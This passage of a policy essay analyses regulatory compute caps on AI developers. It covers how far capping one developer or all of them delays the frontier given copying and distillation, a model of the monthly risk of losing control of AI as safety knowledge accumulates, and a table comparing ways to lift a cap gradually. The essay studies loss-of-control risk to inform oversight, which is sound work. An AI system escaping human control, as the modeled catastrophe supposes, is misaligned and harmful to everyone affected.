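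A one-year freeze on one developer's capabilities compute falls between these cases. It covers nearly all the relevant work but doesn't cut compute below its current level, so the tenfold estimate doesn't apply.

### One capped developer or all of them

None of these estimates gives the delay from capping a single developer, because its rivals keep working. If the capped developer isn't the leader, the cap might hardly change the date at which somebody first builds a given AI. The capped developer would build it later, though copying its rivals could shorten that delay.

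*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models copying between two countries. The follower does its own research and also closes about 10.6% of its gap to the leader each month by copying the leader's methods. In the starting case, the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader.

If that rate held for a capped American company, and the company's own research went at a fraction r of the leader's steady pace, its gap would settle at (1 − r)/0.106 months of the leader's progress. At r = 0.3, the gap would be less than seven months. Even with no research of its own, the company would stay about nine and a half months behind. Gan chose the rate to fit a scenario about two rival countries, so it is only a rough guide to companies that hire each other's staff. The gap would also widen if the leader kept speeding up. Still, the calculation shows why a cap on one company could delay that company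 much less than a cap on everyone would delay the field, which would have no leader to copy.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Companies this short of compute already rely on distillation, which they hope will help them compete.

Capping the leading developer delays the frontier until another developer catches up. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader takes only 4.4 months. An American rival would be more like this second follower, so freezing the leader's compute might delay the frontier by a few months, or by a few weeks if the lead was as short as Anthropic's is according to CA23. These estimates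 assume that the leader stops completely, but a developer whose compute is frozen would keep improving.

A cap on all American developers would delay the frontier more and might slow China as well. The AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

### What the extra time is worth

More time reduces the danger only if safety research makes good use of it. Gan's allocation model puts numbers on this. The company in it starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At any moment the risk of losing control of AI is

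risk per month = (danger of the current models + danger of each new step × speed of progress) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down leaves more time for S to grow, but it also prolongs the danger from current models.

Gan's estimate that the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% assumes that the regulator may take away up to 11.5% of the services customers would have received during the 18 months, and that it uses this allowance for safety research. Most of the research happens early, so that it protects against all the later danger.

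The 51% depends on Gan's inputs to the model. The 75% is a judgment from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan also set the productivity of safety research to match that example, in which a good system of risk limits lowers the chance to 40%. At that setting, a year of safety research using only 5% of compute reduces every later danger by nearly two thirds. If safety research is assumed to be less productive, the same equations give a much smaller fall. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outdoes top experts.

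Gan's model is more useful for deciding who should give up computing. Customers should if they can use all the chips that capability research frees when it finishes, because slowing research would then keep them waiting for a large improvement in service. If they can't use all those chips, capability research should give up computing too. The answer also changes if research initially takes more than about 64% of compute, since cutting research then causes less delay. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers. Under the model, a company like that should take the computing from capability research, as a cap would.

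A cap set at a constant percentage of compute may gain time too early, though. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which a company at full speed crosses in the last three months. According to the AI Futures Project, most of the time gained from such a cap comes at lower levels of capability, when the danger is smaller and the AI systems available to help with safety research are weaker. A regulator could start with a mild cap and tighten it as models improve, but it would need to measure capability well enough to know when to tighten it.

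### When the cap ends

A developer under a cap can still buy chips and use them to serve customers, then move them to research on the day the cap ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap on compute leads to a later burst of progress only if the cap ends suddenly and the developer can catch up to where it would have been without the cap, rather than resuming its old rate of growth.

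It is uncertain how far a developer can catch up after a cap ends. A company that tries a run of 10²⁸ FLOP will probably do better if it did one of 10²⁷ the year before. A capped company may also have lost revenue, investors and staff. But if only one developer is capped, it can learn from rivals that have already done the larger runs. It may also have spent the freeze looking for efficient methods that it would otherwise have neglected. If those methods still work at larger scale, it could end the freeze with better models than its rivals have.

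A developer leaving a cap also needs chips. Epoch AI estimates that buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, while building a large new data center takes one to two years or more. A developer that stopped expanding during its cap could therefore take a long time to catch up. But it might not have to build anything, because a lot of AI compute lies outside the top companies, according to Epoch AI, and some of it may be for rent. So a regulator can't count on a shortage of chips to make the release gradual.

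Suppose a freeze holds a developer at 100 units of capabilities compute a quarter for a year, while its rivals grow from 100 to 400 and continue to quadruple every year. It has kept buying chips at the same rate as they have. The regulator could then lift the cap completely, let the developer's compute double each quarter, or let it grow only at the rivals' rate:

| Quarters after release | Rivals | Cap lifted at once | Doubling each quarter | Growth at the rivals' rate |
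|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 566 | 566 | 200 | 141 |
| 2 | 800 | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,131 | 1,131 | 800 | 283 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 400 |

Lifting the cap all at once quadruples the compute available to a company that has only just fixed its safety faults. Wells Fargo grew by almost 8% in the two quarters after its cap was lifted. If the cap doubles in steps, the developer still catches up within a year, but the regulator can test the models from each step before allowing the next. If the cap grows only at the rivals' rate, the developer stays a year behind permanently, even though the restriction was meant to be temporary.

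The ceiling on the largest training run should rise in steps too. Otherwise a developer with 200 units could put nearly all of them into one run and train a model well beyond any it had tested.

Lifting a cap suddenly is less dangerous for the world if only one developer was capped. That developer would jump to a level its rivals have already reached, so the main risk is that it handles such models worse than they do. If a government lifted caps on every developer at once, they would all jump to levels that nobody had tested. AI Impacts thinks a burst of progress is worst close to very dangerous capabilities, when time for safety research is most valuable. felipecalerof warns that pausing and then resuming too early could leave less time at that stage than not pausing at all. AI Impacts suggests a gradually rising ceiling instead.

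The law has to provide for a gradual release from the start, because a cap can also end when its term expires, a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. The bank rule's growth limit ends all at once, as soon as the bank is adequately capitalized. A compute cap could instead use the test for ending a parent company's guarantee, four good quarters in a row, and allow compute to double once in each quarter that the developer passes its tests.
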